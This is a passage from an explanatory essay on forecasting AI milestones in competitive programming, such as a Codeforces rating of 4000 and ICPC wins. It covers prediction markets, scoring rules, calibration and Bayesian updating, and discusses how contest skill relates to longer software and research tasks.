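The question is about the share of problems solved, so it can resolve without a reported rating. A system could also solve 80% of ordinary contest problems long before it reached a rating of 4000. The median forecast, in 2027, was therefore surprisingly close to Skade's.

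Oddly, the 25% date in Metaculus's October figures had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought that an AI had met the condition and nobody had noticed yet. Others had probably stopped updating, since the number of forecasters rose only from 138 to 141 between February and October.

If the event had not happened by then, the 25% probability assigned to earlier dates no longer applies, and the remaining 75% scales up to 100%. The new median is the date at which the original forecast reached 62.5%, halfway between its 50% and 75% points. This moves the median from May 2027 to sometime in 2028.

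### Predictions by OpenAI and Codeforces users

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a more optimistic prediction in early 2025, while speaking at the University of Tokyo with Kevin Weil, the company's chief product officer (The Rundown AI, *DeepMind's AI math genius*). According to the forum post *We're doing this new project called Stargate*, he ranked o3 as the world's 175th best competitive programmer and an internal model at around 50th, and added that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year".

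Fiftieth place can be far below first in rating because the few people near the top are spread over a wide range. DeepSeek's technical report equated a rating of 3206 with 23rd place in April 2026, so 50th place was probably somewhat below 3200. At that rating, the internal model would have been less than 500 points above o3 and almost 800 below 3985.

Weil similarly said on a podcast that AI could surpass human coders on competitive coding benchmarks by the end of 2025, according to Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil*, which omits the "could" from its headline.

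Neither prediction can be scored, because "maybe" and "could" might mean 20% or 80%. It is also unclear what would count as number one. OpenAI's system came second at the AtCoder heuristic finals in July 2025, The Decoder reports, and solved every problem at the ICPC two months later, but it had no rating above the best human's. Altman and Weil knew about unreleased models, so their optimism was some evidence, but they also had an interest in making their company's progress sound fast.

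Codeforces users have made more precise guesses about when AI would surpass the best competitors. One guessed 8 August 2025, and another said an AI would beat "tourist" in January 2026. A third expected it around 2045 because of diminishing returns. He thought becoming the top legendary grandmaster was a thousand times harder than rising from the lowest title to Candidate Master.

If the milestone was reached at the AtCoder finals of July 2026, the January guess was six months too early, the August guess was eleven months too early, and the 2045 guess was nearly two decades too late. These dates came without probabilities, so we can tell how far off each person was but not whether they were overconfident.

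### Checking forecasts for consistency

Contradictions between forecasts can show that some are wrong before the outcome is known. For example, an AI cannot be more likely to reach a rating of 4000 than to pass 3985 by the same date, because reaching 4000 also means passing 3985.

On 4 April the two Manifold prices were consistent with this rule, at 66% for 4000 and 68% for passing 3985. On 12 April they were 72% and 68%, which appears to break it. A trader could then have tried to profit from the gap by buying a "yes" share on 3985 for 0.68 and a "no" share on 4000 for 0.28, a total of 0.96. Each winning share pays 1, so the possible results are as follows.

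| Highest rating in 2025 | "Yes" on 3985 | "No" on 4000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3985 or less | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3986 to 3999 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4000 or more | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If both markets had accepted the same evidence, the trader would always have got back at least 1 for 0.96, ignoring the effect of the purchases on the price. But the market with brackets accepted any reliable source, whereas the other required a laboratory to announce and verify the rating. If an independent tester had reported 4050, both shares would have been worthless.

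The gap of four percentage points is therefore consistent if traders saw at least a 4% chance of such a report, but they probably hadn't compared the two markets. It's still worth reading the resolution criteria before calling an apparent contradiction an error.

Forecasts of the same event at different times should also fit together. Suppose the 68% in April meant that the event was equally likely to happen on any remaining day of the year, as long as it hadn't happened yet. The daily chance would be about 0.43%. By 12 July, with 172 days left, the probability would have fallen to

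$$1 - (1 - 0.68)^{172/263} \approx 53\%$$

because there were 263 days left on 12 April. The market was at 25%, so the passage of time explains only part of the fall. Traders who expected the event late in the year should have lowered their estimate even less. The rest must have come from news, a changed view of the evidence or new traders.

Skade's three forecasts are similarly consistent with each other. An AI able to dismantle the sun could presumably do mathematics and win programming contests, and at every percentile his date for the contests comes first and his date for the sun last. But his programming forecast conflicts with the markets. A log-normal curve through his 10% and 50% dates gives an 11% chance of reaching 4000 by the end of 2025, against 66% to 72% on Manifold. Skade and the traders all knew about o3, so they must have disagreed about the pace of progress or about what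 would count as reaching 4000.

### Combining forecasts with a trend

When forecasts disagree this much, a forecaster can pool them into one probability. Suppose she has the market's 72% for the end of 2025 and the 15% that the trend model's simulation gives with a 5% chance of a stall. The simplest method is to average them, which gives 43.5%. She can also convert them to odds, 2.57 and 0.176, and take the geometric mean, 0.67, which is a probability of 40%.

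The geometric mean gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100%. This is useful when confident forecasters have good reasons, but a single careless forecast of 0% makes the pooled probability zero. The plain average is safer for combining forecasts from thin markets and anonymous guesses.

On the published record, the market's 72% forecast had a Brier score of 0.52 and the trend model's forecast had a score of 0.02, for an average of 0.27. The pooled forecast of 43.5% scored 0.19. A plain average of probabilities never has a worse Brier score than the average score of the individual forecasts, but it can score worse than the best of them, as it did here.

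The forecaster could also have weighted the two sources unequally. The market had only 28 traders using play money, so she might have given it a quarter of the weight, for a pooled probability of 29%. She should not have given Altman's prediction full weight as another source, since some of the traders had probably heard it. The trend model's 15% also needed a small deduction for the delay before publication.

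A forecaster pooling percentile forecasts should average the probabilities rather than the dates, as with ambiguous wording. An optimist who shared the traders' view in March 2025 might have given 10th, 50th and 90th percentile times of 4, 7 and 14 months, which puts about 70% of the probability before the end of the year. Averaging her median with Skade's would give 18.5 months. But by month 12, she thinks the event is 84% likely to have happened and he thinks it is 16% likely. These average to 50%, so the median of the pooled forecast is 12 months.

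The pooled forecast reaches 10% probability at about 5 months and 90% at about 82 months. The range is wide because the two forecasters disagree. A market with one deadline gives only one point on a forecaster's probability curve, so the optimist's other dates had to be invented.

### Pinball loss

The Brier score works for yes-or-no questions. For a date given with a probability, forecasters often use the pinball loss. If τ is the probability, *q* the forecast time and *y* the actual time, the loss is

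$$L_\tau(q, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1 - \tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

The penalty for a 10% date is 0.9 for each month the event comes early and 0.1 for each month it comes late. For a 90% date, these penalties are reversed. For the median, the penalty is 0.5 per month in either direction.

A forecaster minimizes her expected loss by reporting the dates she actually believes. Moving her 10% date one month later raises her loss by 0.9 if the event comes before that date and lowers it by 0.1 if the event comes after. These effects balance on average when she thinks the event has a 10% chance of coming before the date.

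Two contest results could count as the event in Skade's forecast. OpenAI's system won at the ICPC about six months after the forecast, and GrandCode won its three Codeforces rounds about twelve months after it. A published rating of 4000 could also count as the event, but none had appeared by early December 2026, almost 21 months after the forecast. The losses are measured in months.

| Reading | Time | 10% date (9) | 50% date (30) | 90% date (138) | Total |
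|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC | 6 | 2.7 | 12.0 | 13.2 | 27.9 |
| GrandCode | 12 | 0.3 | 9.0 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
| Published rating of 4000 | Over 20 | At least 1.1 | Unknown | Unknown | At least 12.9 |

The ICPC result came before Skade's 10% date, and GrandCode's wins fell between his 10% date and his median. In both cases, the largest part of the loss came from his 90% date of 11.5 years, which allowed for a long delay that, on these readings, did not happen.

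The difference between the two totals is fairly small because most of each total comes from the two later dates. Taking the logarithm of every time first gives a loss of 1.48 for the ICPC, about twice the 0.73 for GrandCode. Under both versions, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. They should choose a version before the event, or they could later pick the one that gives them a better score.

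A loss is hard to interpret without other forecasts to compare it with, so the next table adds the optimist's forecast, the pool of her forecast with Skade's, and the trend simulation without a stall. The simulation's dates were 7, 28 and 95 months after March 2025. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Event | Skade | Optimist | Pool of the two | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC, 6 months | 27.9 | 1.5 | 10.7 | 20.8 |
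| GrandCode, 12 months | 21.9 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 16.8 |
| Rating of 4000 published after 30 months | 12.9 | 28.5 | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| Rating of 4000 published after 60 months | 27.9 | 73.5 | 31.7 | 24.8 |

The optimist does far better than Skade if either contest counts, but much worse if the answer depends on a rating published in September 2027 or later. Their ranking switches at about 22 months, in January 2027. In every row, the pool's loss is closer to the better forecaster's than to the worse one's, so the pool was a good choice for someone who didn't know which forecaster to trust.

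The trend simulation scores better than Skade in all four rows, mostly because its 90% date was earlier. That doesn't show it was the better forecast, since Skade would have scored better if no AI reached a rating of 4000 for 20 years.

### When the event has not happened yet

An outcome is censored when we know only that it lies beyond some date. For example, when a medical study ends with some patients still alive, researchers know that those patients survived until the end of the study, but not how much longer they will live.

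On the strictest of the three readings, a 4000 rating has not arrived after almost 21 months, so its arrival time is censored at that point. Skade's total loss could still fall to 12.9 if someone publishes the rating in September 2027, his median date. It could also rise without limit, because the pinball loss is infinite for every forecaster who gave a finite date if the event never happens. Forecasters can avoid this by agreeing beforehand to treat any arrival time over, say, 20 years as 20 years.

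It would be a mistake to score the forecast as if the event had happened today, because that would give Skade a meaningless loss of about 17.5. It would also be a mistake to leave the question out until it resolves. A record of only resolved questions will contain too many events that came early, which makes a forecaster look slower to expect progress than she was.

An event that hasn't happened yet (a censored outcome) can still help to compare forecasters, using the probability each gave that it would take this long. The log-normal curve implies that Skade gave a 65% chance that an AI would take longer than 21 months to reach 4000. The optimist gave this only about a 2% chance. If no AI has reached 4000 in those 21 months, the evidence favours Skade's forecast over the optimist's by about 30 to 1.

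That ratio applies only to the question about published ratings. An AI may have been capable of a 4000 rating for months, in which case her forecast of its abilities was better than his. The comparison also depends on the shape of the curve between the stated dates, which neither forecaster specified.

Skade's original forecast put 35% of its probability on dates that have now passed without a rating of 4000. Removing that 35% moves the median from September 2027 to about July 2029. This calculation uses only the fact that no rating of 4000 has appeared. Meanwhile, the frontier record rose from 2724 to 3471, and the trend line from the latest rating still reaches 4000 in September 2027. A forecast made now should start from the latest rating rather than just remove the expired part of an old forecast.

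### How Skade updated

Seven months after making his forecast, Skade judged the ICPC win roughly equivalent to a rating of 4000 because OpenAI's system had won by a significant margin. This reading is generous to the system, which solved only one more problem than the best student team. But it made his forecast look worse, so he had no obvious motive for choosing it.

He concluded that AI was improving faster than he had expected and that competitive programming required less general intelligence than he had thought. He then gave new forecasts for an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy: a 10% chance within 1 year, 50% within 3.3 years and 90% within 18 years. His earlier times, for an AI that could build one around the sun, were 3, 12 and 37 years.

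| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun starts to be used up, forecast of March 2025 | March 2028 | March 2037 | March 2062 |
| Dyson sphere capability, forecast of October 2025 | October 2026 | Early 2029 | October 2043 |

The median moved forward by about eight years. Part of the change comes from the wording, because an AI would be capable of building a Dyson sphere before it began to dismantle the sun. The new forecast also assumed no coordinated slowdown, a stronger condition than before. His view therefore changed by less than the difference between the two sets of dates.

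One person replied that AI surpassing humans at another task was no reason to update, since AlphaZero had surpassed them at games years earlier. Skade answered that he had to update as a matter of probability, but that someone who had already expected superhuman competitive programming by then might not need to.

He was right about this. By the log-normal curve, he had given only about a 4% chance to an AI reaching 4000 within six months. Suppose he had been 80% confident in a slow view of AI progress that gave the event a 2% chance, and 20% confident in a fast view that gave it 12%. The average of the two is 4%. Once the event happens, the probability of the fast view becomes

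$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.12}{0.2 \times 0.12 + 0.8 \times 0.02} = 60\%$$

so his confidence in fast progress should triple. Someone who was already 90% sure of the fast view would rise only to 98%.

The size of the right update depends on these invented numbers and on whether the ICPC result was equivalent to a rating of 4000. If Skade had waited for a published rating, he would not have had an early arrival to react to. He said that other evidence also contributed to his new dates, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole change to one contest. He said he was sharing the dates to show that writing down predictions had been useful to him.

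### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance should happen. With percentile forecasts, about one event in ten should happen before the 10% date, half before the median and nine in ten before the 90% date.

One event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If the ICPC result counts, Skade's event happened before his 10% date, but that happens to a perfectly calibrated forecaster one time in ten. If GrandCode counts, the event fell inside his range, but that would often happen to a badly calibrated forecaster too. RyanBeck's question is no better as a test, although hundreds of people took part. When a group gives an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, that outcome is almost equally likely whether the right probability was 0.1% or 5%.

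A single result is still weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster expects AI progress to be slower than it is, so that 30% of events happen before the dates by which she gave them a 10% chance. An early event is three times as likely for her as for a well-calibrated forecaster, so seeing one triples the odds that a forecaster has this bias. Odds of 1 to 4 would become 3 to 4, which is a good reason to check the forecaster's other predictions.

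If the forecasts were well calibrated, we would expect one of ten independent events to come before its 10% date. Four or more would do so only 1.3% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence of poor calibration. Detecting smaller errors takes more questions. We would need about 50 to distinguish a forecaster whose events come before their 10% dates 10% of the time from one whose events do so 20% of the time, and we would still sometimes be wrong.

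The questions must also be reasonably independent. Skade's forecasts for programming, mathematics and the sun all depend on how fast AI improves. If he underestimated that speed, all three events would probably come earlier than he forecast, and we would learn little more from the three than from one. A better test would mix questions about AI with others on unrelated subjects, though good calibration on elections or the weather might not carry over to AI.

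Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If an event happens in 30% of years, someone who says 30% every year is well calibrated but doesn't distinguish the years when it is more likely from the years when it is less likely. The pinball loss and the Brier score measure that ability as well as calibration, so they are more informative once there are enough questions. Anyone assessing Skade's forecasting should therefore ask him for dozens of short-term predictions with clear resolution criteria and score them all.

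## What a passed threshold shows about other abilities

Most people who ask when an AI will reach a rating of 4000 care more about AI in general than about contests. After OpenAI's win at the ICPC, Skade concluded both that AI was improving faster than he had expected and that contests needed less general intelligence than he had thought. The first conclusion implies that forecasts for mathematics, science and ordinary software work should all be earlier, while the second alone would leave them roughly unchanged.

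### Reasons for a large or a small update

One argument for a large update about other abilities is that the problems are new, so a system can't win a live contest by remembering solutions. For its simulated contests, OpenAI used only rounds held after its models' training data ended, and it also searched for signs that the models had seen the problems. Hard problems also require long reasoning, because one wrong step can ruin the program. The winners also include general models. OpenAI's system at the AtCoder finals used a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which people also use for work unrelated to contests.

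The case for a small update is that contests leave out much of what makes other work difficult. The problem statement contains everything the contestant needs to know, the requirements don't change, and nobody has to maintain the program afterwards. A computer can also grade every attempt, which makes contest problems well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up it measured in AI progress may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

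Both descriptions of contests are accurate, so how much a forecaster should update their estimates of other abilities depends on how closely those abilities have followed contest ratings so far.

### Software scores from GPT-4o to o3

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes two tests of more ordinary programming that OpenAI gave to some of the same models. In SWE-bench Verified, the model has to change existing code to deal with each of 500 real faults and requests from software projects. HackerRank Astra has 65 tasks that involve building features across several files. The table shows the gain at each step, in rating points for Codeforces and percentage points for the other two.

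| Step | Codeforces | SWE-bench Verified | HackerRank Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 450 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| o1-preview to o1 | 415 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| o1 to o3 | 1,051 | 22.8 | Not reported |

SWE-bench scores rose by about 2 percentage points for each 100 rating points at all three steps. Someone who knew only the contest ratings could have predicted the order of the models and roughly how large each gain was. HackerRank Astra scores followed the ratings less closely, since the second step added less than a third as much as the first.

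The gains look much less equal when converted to odds. A rise of 40 percentage points, such as from 30% to 70%, multiplies the odds of success by about five. A rise of 1,916 rating points, the distance from GPT-4o to o3, multiplies the odds of solving a given contest problem by about 60,000. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because scores on a test that mixes very easy and very hard tasks rise slowly even when ability rises fast. Part of o3's rating also came from selecting among 1,162 programs, whereas OpenAI used no special selection strategy on SWE-bench. Still, an AI that has overtaken nearly all human contestants has not necessarily overtaken nearly all professional programmers.

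These results also don't show that learning to win contests made the models better at software. More reinforcement learning could have improved contest and software skills separately. OpenAI could have tested this with o1-ioi, the version of o1 with extra contest training, but it reported no software scores for that model. Wins by a system built just for contests, such as GrandCode, are therefore weaker evidence about other work than wins by a general model would be.

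### Longer software tasks

METR measures AI performance on longer work by time horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. On its January 2026 tasks, METR estimates a time horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (range 3 to 10 minutes) and about two hours for o3 (range 73 to 201 minutes). Using the central estimates, the time horizon doubled about four and a half times from GPT-4o to o3 while the competitive-programming rating rose by 1,916 points, which is one doubling for about every 420 points.

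That ratio did not last. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on a new, harder set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could finish checkable tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. Going from two hours to a working week takes about four doublings. Over the same period, the highest published Codeforces rating rose by only 747 points, or fewer than 200 per doubling.

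Much of the change probably comes from missing ratings and from METR's switch to new tasks. Whatever the cause, a forecaster can't infer from a model's contest rating how long a software task it can complete.

The length also depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a method inspired by METR's to a different set of coding tasks and gets about 24 minutes for GPT-4 and 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's figures for the same models were about 4 minutes and 12 hours. The lengths double rapidly in both sets of results, about every five months in WeirdML's, so the two agree much better on the speed of progress than on the lengths themselves.

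Even within METR's tasks, GPT-5's success depended on the kind of task as well as the length. It had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but METR explains that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

For the November report, METR added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff decided whether they would use them in their own research. They found none good enough. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas all models had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are too few to show how fast judgement is improving, but they do show that it hasn't kept up with programming.

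### Why easily checked tasks run ahead

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (March 2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, tried to explain this unevenness. It looked at software engineering (SWE) tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources, and that don't need many new ideas. It estimated that public models could already complete half of such tasks at lengths that would take a human somewhere between a month and several years. Those lengths are about 20 times what the models could manage on METR's tasks at the time. The author had expected a ratio of about four.

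Redwood's explanation is that easy checking helps both during training and when the model later works on a project. During training, a developer can reward the model for correct work. On a project, the model can write and run its own tests, fix whatever fails and repeat this for days. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project. Redwood thinks the second advantage matters more, because it sees a gap between tasks the AI can check itself and tasks only the developer can check, and a much smaller gap between tasks only the developer can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

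An AI was tested on two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of written guidance, it completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality and the AI tended to stop too early. On a difficult AI research task that was also easy to check, it made only between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, so it spent most of its time on small adjustments.

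Contest problems only partly fit Redwood's category, because their solutions are easy to check but the hard ones require an idea that testing alone won't supply. Redwood lists software with complicated algorithms among the kinds that are harder to build by repeated small fixes. A contest victory is therefore fairly good evidence that an AI can find clever ideas when someone else has stated the problem precisely, but much weaker evidence that it can choose a problem worth solving.

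Reliability is another reason for caution. Redwood expected that by the end of 2026 AIs would succeed half the time on these easily checked tasks when they were years or decades long, but 90% of the time only when they were hours or days long. The shorter length is the one that matters for work such as a hospital's billing system, where an error could do much more harm than the few points lost for a wrong submission in a contest.

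### Research work inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) uses internal data to estimate how often agents completed real work tasks that the company's researchers gave them.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates at least doubled in seven months, so the improvement extends well beyond benchmarks, but it was uneven. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. One might have expected the reverse from an AI that beats the best contest programmers.

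OpenAI's researchers may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, in which case the table understates progress. But according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), staff told the company that people still came up with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

An AI that completes nearly half of its two-to-four-hour tasks has a time horizon of just under three hours on this work, less than a tenth of the time horizon of a working week in METR's results. Part of the difference comes from how people measure human time. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast, which could account for most of the gap.

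The gap is larger if the AI has to succeed 80% of the time. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents managed this only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9 minutes. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Expert speed can't explain the whole gap, so some of it must come from the messiness of real work. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools, so the gap doesn't simply reflect users' mistakes.

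Writing code faster also doesn't speed up a whole project by the same amount. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. But the company did not expect overall progress to speed up as much, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

Even a perfect contest programmer might speed up a software company only modestly, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose it takes a quarter of the work needed to release a program, and the rest goes into deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it with users. If AI made the coding instantaneous, a team could finish a release in 75% of the time and so produce about a third more releases (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33). Further improvements in coding would then add nothing. The real share may be different.

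METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is some evidence of a larger effect. But METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, and Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the speed-up extends to less clearly specified work.

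### A Bayesian example

Suppose a forecaster gave a 10% chance that an AI would win a major programming contest by a certain date, and one does. She had considered three possibilities: her view of AI was about right, progress was faster than she thought, or contests needed less general ability than she thought. For simplicity, assume that exactly one is true. The third column gives the chance of a win by that date under each.

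| Possibility | Belief before | Chance of an early win | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her view was right | 60% | 5% | 3% | 30% |
| Progress is faster | 20% | 15% | 3% | 30% |
| Contests need less general ability | 20% | 20% | 4% | 40% |

The products add up to 10%, the chance she originally gave the win. Dividing each product by 10% gives her new beliefs. She should now be fairly sure that she was wrong about something, but the win has raised her belief in faster progress only from 20% to 30%.

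Contest results alone can do little to separate the last two possibilities, because both make an early win likely. She needs a measure that would probably differ between them, such as the length of software tasks AI can complete. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, suggested that very fast progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Suppose she gives an eight-hour horizon by that date a 50% chance if progress is faster, and a 10% chance under each of the other possibilities.

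| Possibility | After the early win | If AI also reaches eight hours | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her view was right | 30% | 14% | 35% |
| Progress is faster | 30% | 68% | 19% |
| Contests need less general ability | 40% | 18% | 46% |

If the software result is disappointing, her belief in faster progress falls back to about where it started, even though the contest result surprised her. She should then conclude mainly that contests were easier for AI than she had thought.

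The effect on her other forecasts follows from these numbers. Say she thinks AI has a 50% chance of automating most software work by some later date if progress is faster, and a 20% chance otherwise. Her overall probability was 26% before the contest, and the early win raises it to 29%. Good software results would then raise it to 40%, while disappointing ones would return it to 26%.

When OpenAI's system won at the ICPC in September 2025, Greenblatt, a forecaster at Redwood, thought AI progress was closer to the disappointing case. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, and he judged that progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. Stronger evidence from software work came in 2026. By March, he had raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, mainly because of new models and large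 software projects, not contests.

The two pieces of evidence are only approximately independent once we know which possibility is true, although the example treats them as fully so, because the same reinforcement learning can improve both contest programs and easily checked software. A careful forecaster would therefore update somewhat less on good software results than the table suggests, and give more weight to evidence from tasks that require judgement.

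### Thresholds after the best humans

A system that beats every human contestant can still improve, but forecasters learn little from further wins against the same people. They can instead ask about thresholds that still separate strong systems from each other.

Sakana spent about $1,300 on the system that won a four-hour AtCoder contest. A forecaster could set a cost threshold by asking when a system will first win a comparable contest for $10. If the cost halved every six months, this would take about three and a half years, or seven halvings. The date would matter to people without a laboratory's budget, and developers could not meet the threshold just by buying more computing power.

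A threshold could also count only a system's first submission to each problem. METR avoids reporting time horizons at 99% reliability because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. Codeforces is better suited to measuring such high reliability because it publishes hundreds of new problems a year. Out of 400 problems, a system that solves 99% at the first attempt would fail about four, while one that solves 99.9% would have about a two-in-three chance of failing none. This threshold could remain informative for some time because an AI can win contests while making occasional mistakes on easy problems.

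Open-ended optimisation (heuristic) contests, where contestants look for the best approximate answer, also leave more room to compare AI systems. Two systems that solve every problem in an ordinary contest are tied on problems solved, but in a heuristic contest one can still find a better answer than the other. People no longer lead AI in these contests, though. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as "Psyho", narrowly beat OpenAI's model in the heuristic division of the AtCoder finals, but Understanding AI reports that in 2026 OpenAI's system won easily, even though the organisers chose a problem meant to favour humans.

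Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score. Organisers could measure this by letting the best contestants continue until they catch up. The extra time would show how large the lead was, which a rating can't do once the AI always wins. This would be expensive, and if people never caught up, the result would again be only a lower bound.

All of these contests still use automatic scoring. For evidence about judgement, a forecaster could ask when METR will first use an AI-designed evaluation in its own research. Contest organisers could run a similar test by reviewing problem proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. The results would depend on human opinions and probably come in slowly. But the first accepted AI proposal might be more useful for predicting when AI will do research on its own than another 500-point rise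 in rating.
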